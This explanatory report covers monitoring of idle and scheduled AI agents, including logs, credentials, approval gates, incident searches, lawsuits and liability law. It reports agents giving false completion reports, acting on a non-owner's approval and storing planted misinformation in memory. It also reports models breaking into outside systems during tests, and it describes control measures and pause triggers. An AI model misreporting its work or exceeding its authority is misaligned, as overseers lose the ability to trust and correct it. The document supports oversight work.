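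OpenClaw now has an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session with no earlier conversation. This should keep misinformation from passing directly from a heartbeat into the agent's next answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest this kind of isolation but did not test it. It would not help if the agent wrote the misinformation to a memory file that later sessions read.

### What the log has to record

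Suppose the office agent reads an email on Saturday that nobody else has seen, and on Monday it recommends a new supplier because of it. Once the email's claim is in the agent's memory, it looks like information that was already there. To trace the claim, staff need a log of its source, the time and the exact change to the memory.

The recorded source should include the sender or web address, and whether outsiders can write there. The log should record when the agent read the text and when it saved it, because the two can be days apart. In the experiments, the agents read the misleading post during a heartbeat but saved it after a user's request. If the log showed only the save, a reader could wrongly conclude that the misinformation came from the user.

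When an agent's memory changes, the log should keep the text from before and after so that staff can reverse the change. A hash is not enough, because it would show only that the memory changed, which happens all the time for good reasons.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) lists questions to ask about anything an agent has stored, including whether it is current, whether it comes from a trustworthy source, whether it may influence the task in hand, and whether it is a passive fact or a commitment the agent can carry out. The last distinction is useful for deciding what to review first, because an agent that has stored "pay the invoice on Friday" can move money when nobody is in the office, while the stored fact "the invoice is due on Friday" can mislead someone.

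The agent should not be able to edit this log. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. The guidance, written with the American agencies CISA and NSA and cybersecurity centres in Canada, New Zealand and Britain, also tells operators to record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. The agencies acknowledge that such logs can become huge and repetitive. For a run that finds no problems, one line with the time, the sources and the result may be enough.

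### Two weeks with agents in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested OpenClaw agents under less controlled conditions in February 2026. They ran six agents around the clock on separate virtual machines, four using the model Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat service Discord. They could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

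The agents rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal, and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Before an OpenClaw upgrade on February 10, scheduled jobs also often failed to run. People noticed some of these failures and restarted the jobs by hand, which they could not do if the agents were left unattended over a weekend.

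The researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop. They eventually restricted it to unread messages. In an office, an agent with this fault that woke every half hour could send the same person 124 replies between Friday evening and Monday morning.

In another case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner gave it a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. The researcher later asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, and eventually proposed resetting its whole email account. It asked for confirmation, and the researcher agreed twice. The agent then reported that it had reset the account, but it had actually disabled its own email program, and it had not properly checked that the password was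 gone.

An approval step would not have prevented this, since the agent asked for approval and got it from someone with no authority to give it. A log of the agent's own reports would not have revealed the result either, so a monitor has to check the mailbox directly. In several cases, Shapira and colleagues found that agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted the report.

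The researchers set out to find failures, not to measure how common they are, so the cases show only what can happen. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for several users at once. People started most of the actions, so the study is better evidence about agents with broad access than about heartbeats.

### Dormant agents with working credentials

An agent that falls out of use can keep its access, like any other system that nobody formally retires. If the hospital's finance team stops using a budget agent in May, the agent's passwords and keys may still open the finance system in September.

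The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, comparing it periodically with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not in it. But that comparison misses keys that still work after their agent has stopped. If the registry lists 12 agents with one key each, and the hospital's systems accept 15 keys, three keys belong to unlisted agents, running or not. The hospital should therefore also get a list of working keys from each service.

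Each entry in the registry should name a person who is responsible for the agent, and the hospital should name a replacement when that person leaves. The entry should also give a date on which the agent's access ends unless the responsible person renews it, so that an agent everyone has forgotten about loses its access.

The agencies go further and recommend credentials that expire as soon as a job ends. The office agent could get a new credential at each wake-up and lose it when the run ends. If a run takes a minute on average, the agent would have access for about two hours of the weekend instead of 62. Services must also check permissions at every request. The agencies warn that a service that checks only at start-up may keep accepting an agent after the agent's rights have changed.

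An agent that relies on short-lived credentials can't work if the system that issues them fails, so a standby agent may fail just when the hospital needs it. The regular test of a standby system should therefore include getting a new credential.

Any request from a dormant agent should set off an alarm. For an agent with a heartbeat, the alarm must compare activity with the schedule. If the agent wakes on the hour and the half hour, staff should investigate a login at 2:17 a.m. A thief could time a login to match the schedule, so the hospital should also check that each service recorded no more logins than appear in the agent's own log.

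Like other stored systems, dormant agents miss security patches. OSV's *CVE-2026-43578* (2026) describes a critical flaw in OpenClaw versions from 2026.3.31 up to but not including 2026.4.10. A check that should have reduced a heartbeat's privileges missed messages from some finished background commands, which allowed attackers to gain privileges. An agent the hospital stored in early April could still have the flaw in July.

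Deleting an agent's program may leave behind its keys, scheduled jobs and any sub-agents (agents it started to do part of its work). The owner should first stop the timer and the jobs, then stop the sub-agents, revoke the keys, and save the log and memory in case of an investigation. Finally, the owner should try an old key to confirm that the service refuses it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends time limits that shut an agent down if it loses the agent or person in charge of it.

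### When a person has to approve

People can't approve everything an agent does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People can review less important actions later in batches.

The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses similar criteria to decide which agents most need automatic monitors that can stop them as they work. It considers the stakes, whether anyone can undo the action, and what the agent's design allows it to do. The office agent is a mixed case by these criteria. Scheduling and summarising are low-stakes, but the report classes sending messages and deleting data as irreversible, and it counts memory that persists between sessions as a reason for more monitoring.

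The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The NSA (2026) announced this guidance on April 30. In a July follow-up, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt an agent.

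Both the Singapore Consensus and the agencies would let an agent do more without approval as it proves reliable, but it is hard to decide how much proof to require. If the office agent gets through one weekend of 124 wake-ups without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.4% per wake-up (at the 95% confidence level), or about three errors per weekend on average. A record from working hours is also weak evidence about weekends, because staff may have corrected mistakes without reporting them.

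The most detailed of these documents, the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, extends NIST's framework to agents. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), it calls for automatic activity logs, real-time detection of failures, and emergency shutdowns when an agent goes beyond what it is authorised to do. Before restarting an agent, an organisation must investigate why it was shut down.

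In Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, Eran Kahana objects that the profile's checks come too late. Under the profile's recommendation Map 3.5, a person reviews the agent after a set period without supervision, after a set number of calls to other software, or when it asks for something outside its scope. Kahana notes that an agent writing a report may search, fetch data, delegate work and revise the result within a single run, so it may have already made the important decisions when it reaches the limit on calls. Kahana would instead require a person's approval before specified risky actions.

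Call counts are an unreliable trigger for review. If the limit is 50 calls and the agent emails confidential files on its third, the reviewer won't find out until 47 calls later. Time limits are even weaker for heartbeats. OpenClaw normally stops a heartbeat after ten minutes, so a one-hour limit per run would never take effect, even though the agent had gone 62 hours without supervision. Any limit on unsupervised activity needs to apply to the total across all runs since a person last checked.

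Kahana is right about some of the thresholds but wrong to describe the profile's oversight as only retrospective, because the profile doesn't rely only on counts. PPC Land reports that it also calls for human approval of any external communication and for checks on an agent's plans before the agent carries them out. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) lists another of its recommendations, Govern 2.1, under which organisations should define checkpoints within the agent's workflow. The Map 3.5 trigger for requests outside the agent's scope can also work in advance, if the software checks each request before granting it.

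Kahana argues that agents don't work in separate steps where a checkpoint could fit, but the proposed remedy, an approval gate, also needs such a step. In practice there usually is one, because the model only requests a tool and other software runs it. That software can wait for a person's approval before it sends an email.

Approval gates also have weaknesses. The wrong person may approve an action, as in the email case in *Agents of Chaos*. People may also approve too readily when there are many requests, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes to fatigue and excessive trust in automation. And checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many small actions, which counting them can catch. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats auditing afterwards, real-time monitoring and steering as separate practices. The office agent needs approval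 gates for actions that nobody can undo, and limits on the total number of other actions.

Kahana's criticism of shutdown is more persuasive. Stopping an agent doesn't stop the sub-agents it has already started or cancel the keys it has given them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends passing the shutdown signal on to every sub-agent. Revoking the keys is a useful backup because it works even if a sub-agent doesn't respond to the signal.

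### A monitoring schedule for one weekend

The office agent could run on the following schedule. The figures are illustrative, and a hospital would adjust them after a few weeks of use. The agent reads an office inbox that patients don't use, updates the calendar and writes drafts. It can't see medical records, and each heartbeat runs in a fresh session.

| When | What the hospital checks | What happens next |
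|---|---|---|
| Before any external email, deletion, payment or change of access | Whether an authorised member of staff has approved it | The software holds the action until someone does |
| Every wake-up | Start time, sources, tool calls, tokens and memory changes; whether the instructions and checklist match the approved versions | The software logs the result and pauses the agent if it breaks a rule |
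| Saturday, Sunday and Monday, 10 minutes each | New memories, held actions and five all-clear runs chosen at random | The person on duty approves, rejects or reverses them |
| Every Friday afternoon, 30 minutes | Registry, working keys, scheduled jobs, software version and new security notices | The owner removes old access, installs patches and tests the alarm and the pause |

The weekly check is on Friday because a fault not found until Monday could cause harm all weekend. The owner tests the alarm by sending the inbox a harmless message that should trigger an alert, then confirming that the alert reaches the person on duty.

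An agent's new memories based on outside sources stay in a separate file until someone approves them. Before approval, the agent can quote the original source, such as an email, but can't present its claims as established knowledge.

These events pause the agent immediately:

- The agent wakes without a scheduled reason, or someone uses its credentials between wake-ups.
- Its instructions, checklist, permissions or model change without approval.
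- It tries to answer the same message twice.
- It makes more than 30 tool calls or uses more than 50,000 tokens in one wake-up, or uses more than 500,000 tokens in a day.
- It tries to alter its log, or an entry is missing for a run that took place.

Software outside the agent pauses it by stopping its timer, scheduled jobs and any sub-agents, and by revoking its credentials. The software keeps the logs and forwards new mail to the person on duty. If the agent misses two wake-ups in a row, the right response is an alert rather than a pause, since the agent has apparently already stopped.

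These rules need a very low rate of false alarms. If they wrongly pause the agent at 1% of wake-ups, the chance of at least one mistaken pause in a weekend is 71%. At 0.1%, the chance is 12%. Most held actions can wait until the morning review, because a pause is a nuisance only if someone has to deal with it at night.

Heartbeats cost little to run if each one starts a fresh session. OpenClaw estimates that such a run uses 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, compared with about 100,000 when the model receives the full conversation history. At 5,000 tokens each, 124 runs use 620,000 tokens, which would cost $1.86 at $3 per million. The Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so a second model that reviews every run might add another $1.86. If 100 emails of 1,000 tokens each arrive and both models read them, that would add another 60 cents.

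Computing costs a little over $4 in total. The checks take an hour of staff time, at an assumed $40 an hour, so the whole weekend costs about $44. In a shared session, the agent and its monitor could use $75 worth of tokens, which would raise the total to about $115. Waking the agent every two hours instead of every half hour would save less than $3 with fresh sessions, but an urgent message might wait up to two hours.

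The hospital could also switch off the heartbeat on Friday and revoke the agent's credentials until Monday. That would save most of the $44 and leave the agent nothing to do or misremember over the weekend. Running the agent on weekends is worthwhile only if the office regularly gets urgent mail then that the person on duty would otherwise miss.

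## From records to accountability: what monitoring has made possible

Suppose the office agent accepts false bank details for a supplier from a fraudulent email on Saturday. On Monday a clerk asks the agent for the supplier's details and sends $40,000 to a thief. The agent's log may show exactly how this happened, but somebody has to act on it to try to recover the money or prevent a repeat.

TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines accountability as being able to determine who is responsible when an AI system causes harm, whom to ask for compensation, and how to make the consequences meaningful. A monitoring record leads to accountability only if five conditions hold, and each can fail more easily when people believe a system is idle.

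| Condition | In the bank-details case | How it can fail when the system seems idle |
|---|---|---|
| A record exists | The log has an entry for Saturday's wake-up | The software logs only users' requests |
| The record shows what happened | The entry gives the email, its sender and the change to the agent's memory | The entry shows only that the run finished |
| The record identifies who could have acted | The registry names the agent's owner and the person on duty | The owner left in May and has no successor |
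| Someone entitled to see the record reads it | An auditor or the supplier's lawyer asks for it | Nobody asks for records from a weekend when the office was closed |
| Consequences follow | The hospital recovers the money or changes its rules | The software contract covers only faults during "use" |

If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

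Accountability often depends on who had a warning and what they did about it, which is easier to establish than why a model produced a particular output. The hospital can establish it without knowing why the model treated the email as genuine. TRENDS Research argues that nobody can realistically trace a harmful output back to a design decision, because the output depends on training data, the model and its surroundings in ways that even developers don't understand. That fairly describes how hard it is to explain why a model wrote a particular sentence, but accountability often doesn't require that explanation.

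It is easier to establish who was responsible if the organisation assigned responsibilities in advance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a matrix that sets out what each group, from managers to end users, should do at every stage from the first idea to monitoring. An outside assessor then interviews each group to check that it did so. The researchers tried this on only two tools, a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts, so the evidence that it works is limited. They also observe that audits of AI systems rarely lead to accountability, partly because auditors concentrate on the model's results and neglect the organisation around it.

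### Records that nobody had read

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on July 30.

That search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record was by then about seven months old, and the company found it only because outsiders were going to look at the files.

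Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. This is good evidence that the larger set contained no others that serious, though it depends on the first scan picking out the right transcripts and on Claude judging other Claude models accurately.

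People had little reason to search for break-ins in tests they thought were offline, just as a hospital has little reason to read the log of a model it thinks is off. In both cases, someone should check that belief against an independent source, such as the network's record of connections.

A monitor can also be off while the system it should watch is in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. The company could count the chats, so some record of them survived, but the filters couldn't flag any of them while they were off.

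### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The account that follows is theirs, and no court has made findings on it.

The parents base much of their case on OpenAI's own monitoring. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that the company's moderation software scored every message and image as it arrived and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, a figure Fortune (2025) also reported. According to the complaint, 181 of these messages were flagged with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and the number of flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 by April.

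By the end, according to the complaint, Adam and ChatGPT were exchanging more than 650 messages a day. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a person with that many messages would get about five false flags a week. Twenty in a week would be very unlikely by chance, so counting the flags on each account could have raised an alarm, even though more than half of the flags had a confidence of 50% or less. It would also have picked out some people in no danger, such as novelists writing about suicide.

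Adam's last image, sent on the day he died, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. If so, the software failed because it judged the image without the months of conversation before it. The parents say OpenAI was able to analyse whole conversations, end them or send them to human reviewers. They point out that it already blocked requests for copyrighted text. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* also reported this contrast.

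These allegations do not show what anyone at OpenAI knew. The company offers its moderation tool to outside developers, who can run old messages through it at any time, so a court may have to establish whether each score existed while Adam was alive and whether a person or another program received it. If nobody received a score, that is evidence of poor design, but it would be worse if an employee read the score and ignored it.

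The parents gained access to the record partly by luck. They found the conversations by searching their son's devices after he died, and their lawyers argue that OpenAI's part in his death would otherwise have stayed hidden.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. According to Fortune, the company also said its new GPT-5 update had made progress on sycophancy and emotional reliance. The parents' lawyers then used OpenAI's published test results for GPT-5, which included new scores for the older model, GPT-4o. In tests with requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts and 73.5% in longer conversations.

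Other families have sued OpenAI over similar deaths. In December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described them as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible. State attorneys general also filed eight separate suits on October 14, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analyse in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The suits involve the same outside lawyers and share long identical passages.

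### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five students and an educational assistant at a local school, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 and banned the account, but had not told the police.

Here the monitoring worked and people read what it found, but the decision they made is disputed. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), summarising Guardian reporting, says the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning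 Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, OpenAI replied that its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for going to the police.

Almost eight months passed between the flag and the attack. A threshold that requires an imminent attack will exclude most early warnings, even alarming ones. But with a looser threshold, police would receive the names of many harmless people. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent conversations, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If a rule flags eight of those ten and 5% of the others, police would receive about 508 names, about 500 of which would belong to harmless people.

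A company could reduce both kinds of error by reviewing difficult cases more than once. It could record who recommended a referral, who refused it and why, then have someone else review the refusal a month later. The reviewer would have to look beyond the banned account, because the ban makes it idle while the person may carry on planning with a new account or another company's chatbot.

The attack has led to many lawsuits but no ruling on who was responsible. Victims' families filed seven, and Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, reports another 30 from people including school staff and students. British Columbia sued on September 21. Its central complaint, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, is that OpenAI failed to notify the authorities. The province wants damages and a court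 order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

By then OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the court grants them, the cases could end before the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand the company's internal messages. The public would have to judge OpenAI's decision from what the company and whistleblowers chose to say about it.

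### What outside reviewers can see

Lawsuits come after harm. An outside review can come before it, but the reviewers depend on what the company shows them.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". An appendix to the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. It covers automated reviews after the fact and controls that block an action before it happens.

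For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the fuller internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version persuaded them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader could not have discovered this from the public report alone.

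In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report and could not check it against the underlying logs. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. The reviewers say they did not change any conclusion. Anthropic used neither power, but a company may not use such powers until the criticism is serious.

METR had better access to the evidence for a later review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not see it. The company said this was to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could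 not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know on which points. The same arrangement would suit reviews of monitoring, where publishing every weakness could help an attacker.

### How liability law uses the records

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a way to obtain such evidence. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can include medically recognised harm to mental health. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses.

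Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence suited products that stay the same after sale, such as kettles, better than hosted models, which suppliers can change every week. Under the new directive, the maker can't use it if the defect comes from something still within its control, such as an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. If a supplier silently changes a hosted model and the new version injures someone, the supplier can't escape liability by showing that the defect was absent at the original sale.

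Drift is a harder case because the maker has changed nothing. If a sepsis model gets worse because hospitals adopt new diagnosis codes, an injured patient could argue that safety required an update that the maker failed to supply. The maker's monitoring records would then be central, because they could show when the maker learned of the decline. If the maker supplied an update but the hospital never installed it on a stored copy, the directive's preamble indicates that the maker is not liable. The patient would have to sue the hospital under national law instead.

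The directive also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has shown that the claim is plausible. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

This rule makes it risky to hide a log, but a company can't disclose a log that it never kept or has already deleted. The law partly addresses this by requiring courts to presume a defect if a product also breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Under the preamble, this includes products that lack legally required logging. The presumption therefore helps most where another law, such as the EU AI Act, requires records. The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue over careless use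 of AI, but has withdrawn it.

### Reporting incidents to American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

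These laws are designed for catastrophes. California's definition covers the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, if any of these leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Finally, it covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

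On the facts alleged, Adam Raine's death and the Tumbler Ridge attack probably would not count as critical safety incidents under California's law. The four break-ins during Anthropic's tests probably would not either, since there is no sign that they injured anyone. The law doesn't cover a hospital's sepsis model.

Like the EU's deadlines, the time limit starts only when someone discovers the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. If such an incident were reportable, cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would shorten the total delay by 12 days, while searching the transcripts monthly could shorten it by six months.

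California exempts the reports from public records requests and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. This confidentiality should make companies more willing to give details, but it will also make it hard for outsiders to check whether the state acted on a particular report.

### How much monitoring takes place

These laws depend on records, and the available figures suggest that many organisations keep few. TRENDS Research cites a 2025 governance survey by Gradient Flow, an AI research and publishing company, in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their working AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies the figure was 9%.

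TRENDS Research doesn't give the sample size, how respondents were chosen or how the question was worded, and each could change the result considerably. An organisation that monitors accuracy but not misuse might answer either way. People who agree to answer a survey about AI governance may be more interested in the subject than most, in which case the true figures would be lower.

ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, on whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. Of these, 31% had, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

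The 35% may be the most important result, because it is the respondents' job to know. The figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if a sample of this size were random, and ECRI does not describe its sample as random. The survey also can't show how often AI systems make mistakes, since one respondent might have seen a single error and another a hundred.

Evidence from published studies seems bleaker. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of AI systems in clinical use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to oversee the system afterwards.

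Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was entirely absent, but the finding is only that none of the 12 studies reported formal oversight. A hospital can have oversight that a paper doesn't mention, particularly if the researchers wrote the paper soon after launch. It can also monitor a model automatically without giving clinicians a formal role. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, a result of none in 12 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 22% of such studies reporting formal oversight.

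The three figures measure different things, so it would be wrong to average them or treat them as confirming one number. But all three show that an organisation can't assume its suppliers or partners are monitoring. None separates systems in daily use from those on standby or in storage, where monitoring is probably rarer still.

### The incentive not to look

Companies have a legal reason to monitor little, because one that has recorded 377 warnings looks worse in court than one that recorded none. In American negligence cases, courts consider what a defendant knew or should have known, and proof that a company knew of a danger and carried on can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to measure less, delete records sooner and keep worries out of emails. That lawyer could cite the Raine case, in which the parents used OpenAI's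 flags, its public admission and its improved tests against it.

A company that chooses not to monitor its systems can still be liable for the harm they cause. Under a "should have known" standard, ignorance is no defence if a reasonable company would have looked. Bank supervisors, auditors and standards bodies all recommend monitoring, so it is getting harder to argue that a reasonable company would not do it. Strict product liability doesn't depend on what the company knew. The EU directive does excuse a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a maker gains nothing under that test by avoiding finding out.

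American federal courts also expect companies to preserve relevant electronic records once a lawsuit is likely. If a company destroys them to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to the company. These rules don't help if the records were never made.

Other rules make it safer to learn from a failure. In federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury as proof that the product was defective. California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, so companies sued there have less protection. In health care, a 2005 federal law shields reports to patient safety organisations from most use in court. One such organisation, run by ECRI and an affiliate, has collected more than eight million reports. AI companies have no general equivalent.

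Whether these answers are enough depends on how easily victims can prove their cases without the company's records. Suppose a company that doesn't monitor injures ten people a year, and each successful claim costs it $1 million. If it monitored and fixed what it found, it would injure only two, but its records would prove that it had known of the danger, so each claim would cost $3 million.

| What the company does | Injuries a year | Share of victims who win | Cost of claims |
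|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and fixes faults | 2 | All | $6 million |
| Monitors but fixes nothing | 10 | All | $30 million |
| Doesn't monitor; victims can prove their cases | 10 | All | $10 million |
| Doesn't monitor; victims usually can't | 10 | One in five | $2 million |

Monitoring and fixing faults costs a company less than not looking when victims can prove their cases without its monitoring records. If they usually can't, not looking saves the company $4 million a year and injures eight more people. The objection therefore holds where victims have little access to evidence. The remedy there is to require basic logs and let courts draw conclusions when they are missing. Making records less useful to victims would also protect a company that monitors and fixes nothing.

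### Sharing the data with authorities

In 2024 Stein and Dunlop argued that governments should require companies to share some of their monitoring data, instead of waiting for lawsuits to expose it. They wanted regulators to know which organisations have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what harms or near misses result. At the time, reports of AI incidents came only through voluntary schemes, and competition authorities could generally ask about a model's customers only when reviewing particular mergers.

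They draw a comparison with industries that already share sensitive data. Britain's Office for National Statistics, for example, continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies and publishes statistics from it. They caution that incident reporting in health care works best when standard corrective actions follow, and that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths only in high-income countries. A database of AI failures would not improve anything if no regulator had the staff to read it.

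Data on use would make incident reports much more informative. Ten serious errors are alarming if hospitals used a model 1,000 times but may be tolerable if they used it ten million times. A regulator that receives only incident reports can't tell these cases apart, and might punish a company for having the most widely used product or for reporting its errors most honestly.

The main danger is state surveillance. Stein and Dunlop accept that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, and mention that monitoring of use could be restricted to high-risk industries and businesses that run autonomous agents. Regulators could still learn a lot within that limit. For example, they could find out from a customer list that 40 hospitals depend on the same model, without reading any conversations.

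Such a list would be especially useful for idle systems, provided it records connections as well as traffic. A hospital's standby tool may rely on an old hosted model but send it no requests for months, so the supplier's usage figures would suggest that nobody needs the model. If the supplier plans to retire it, a regulator with a list of connected hospitals could make sure each one hears about the retirement in time.
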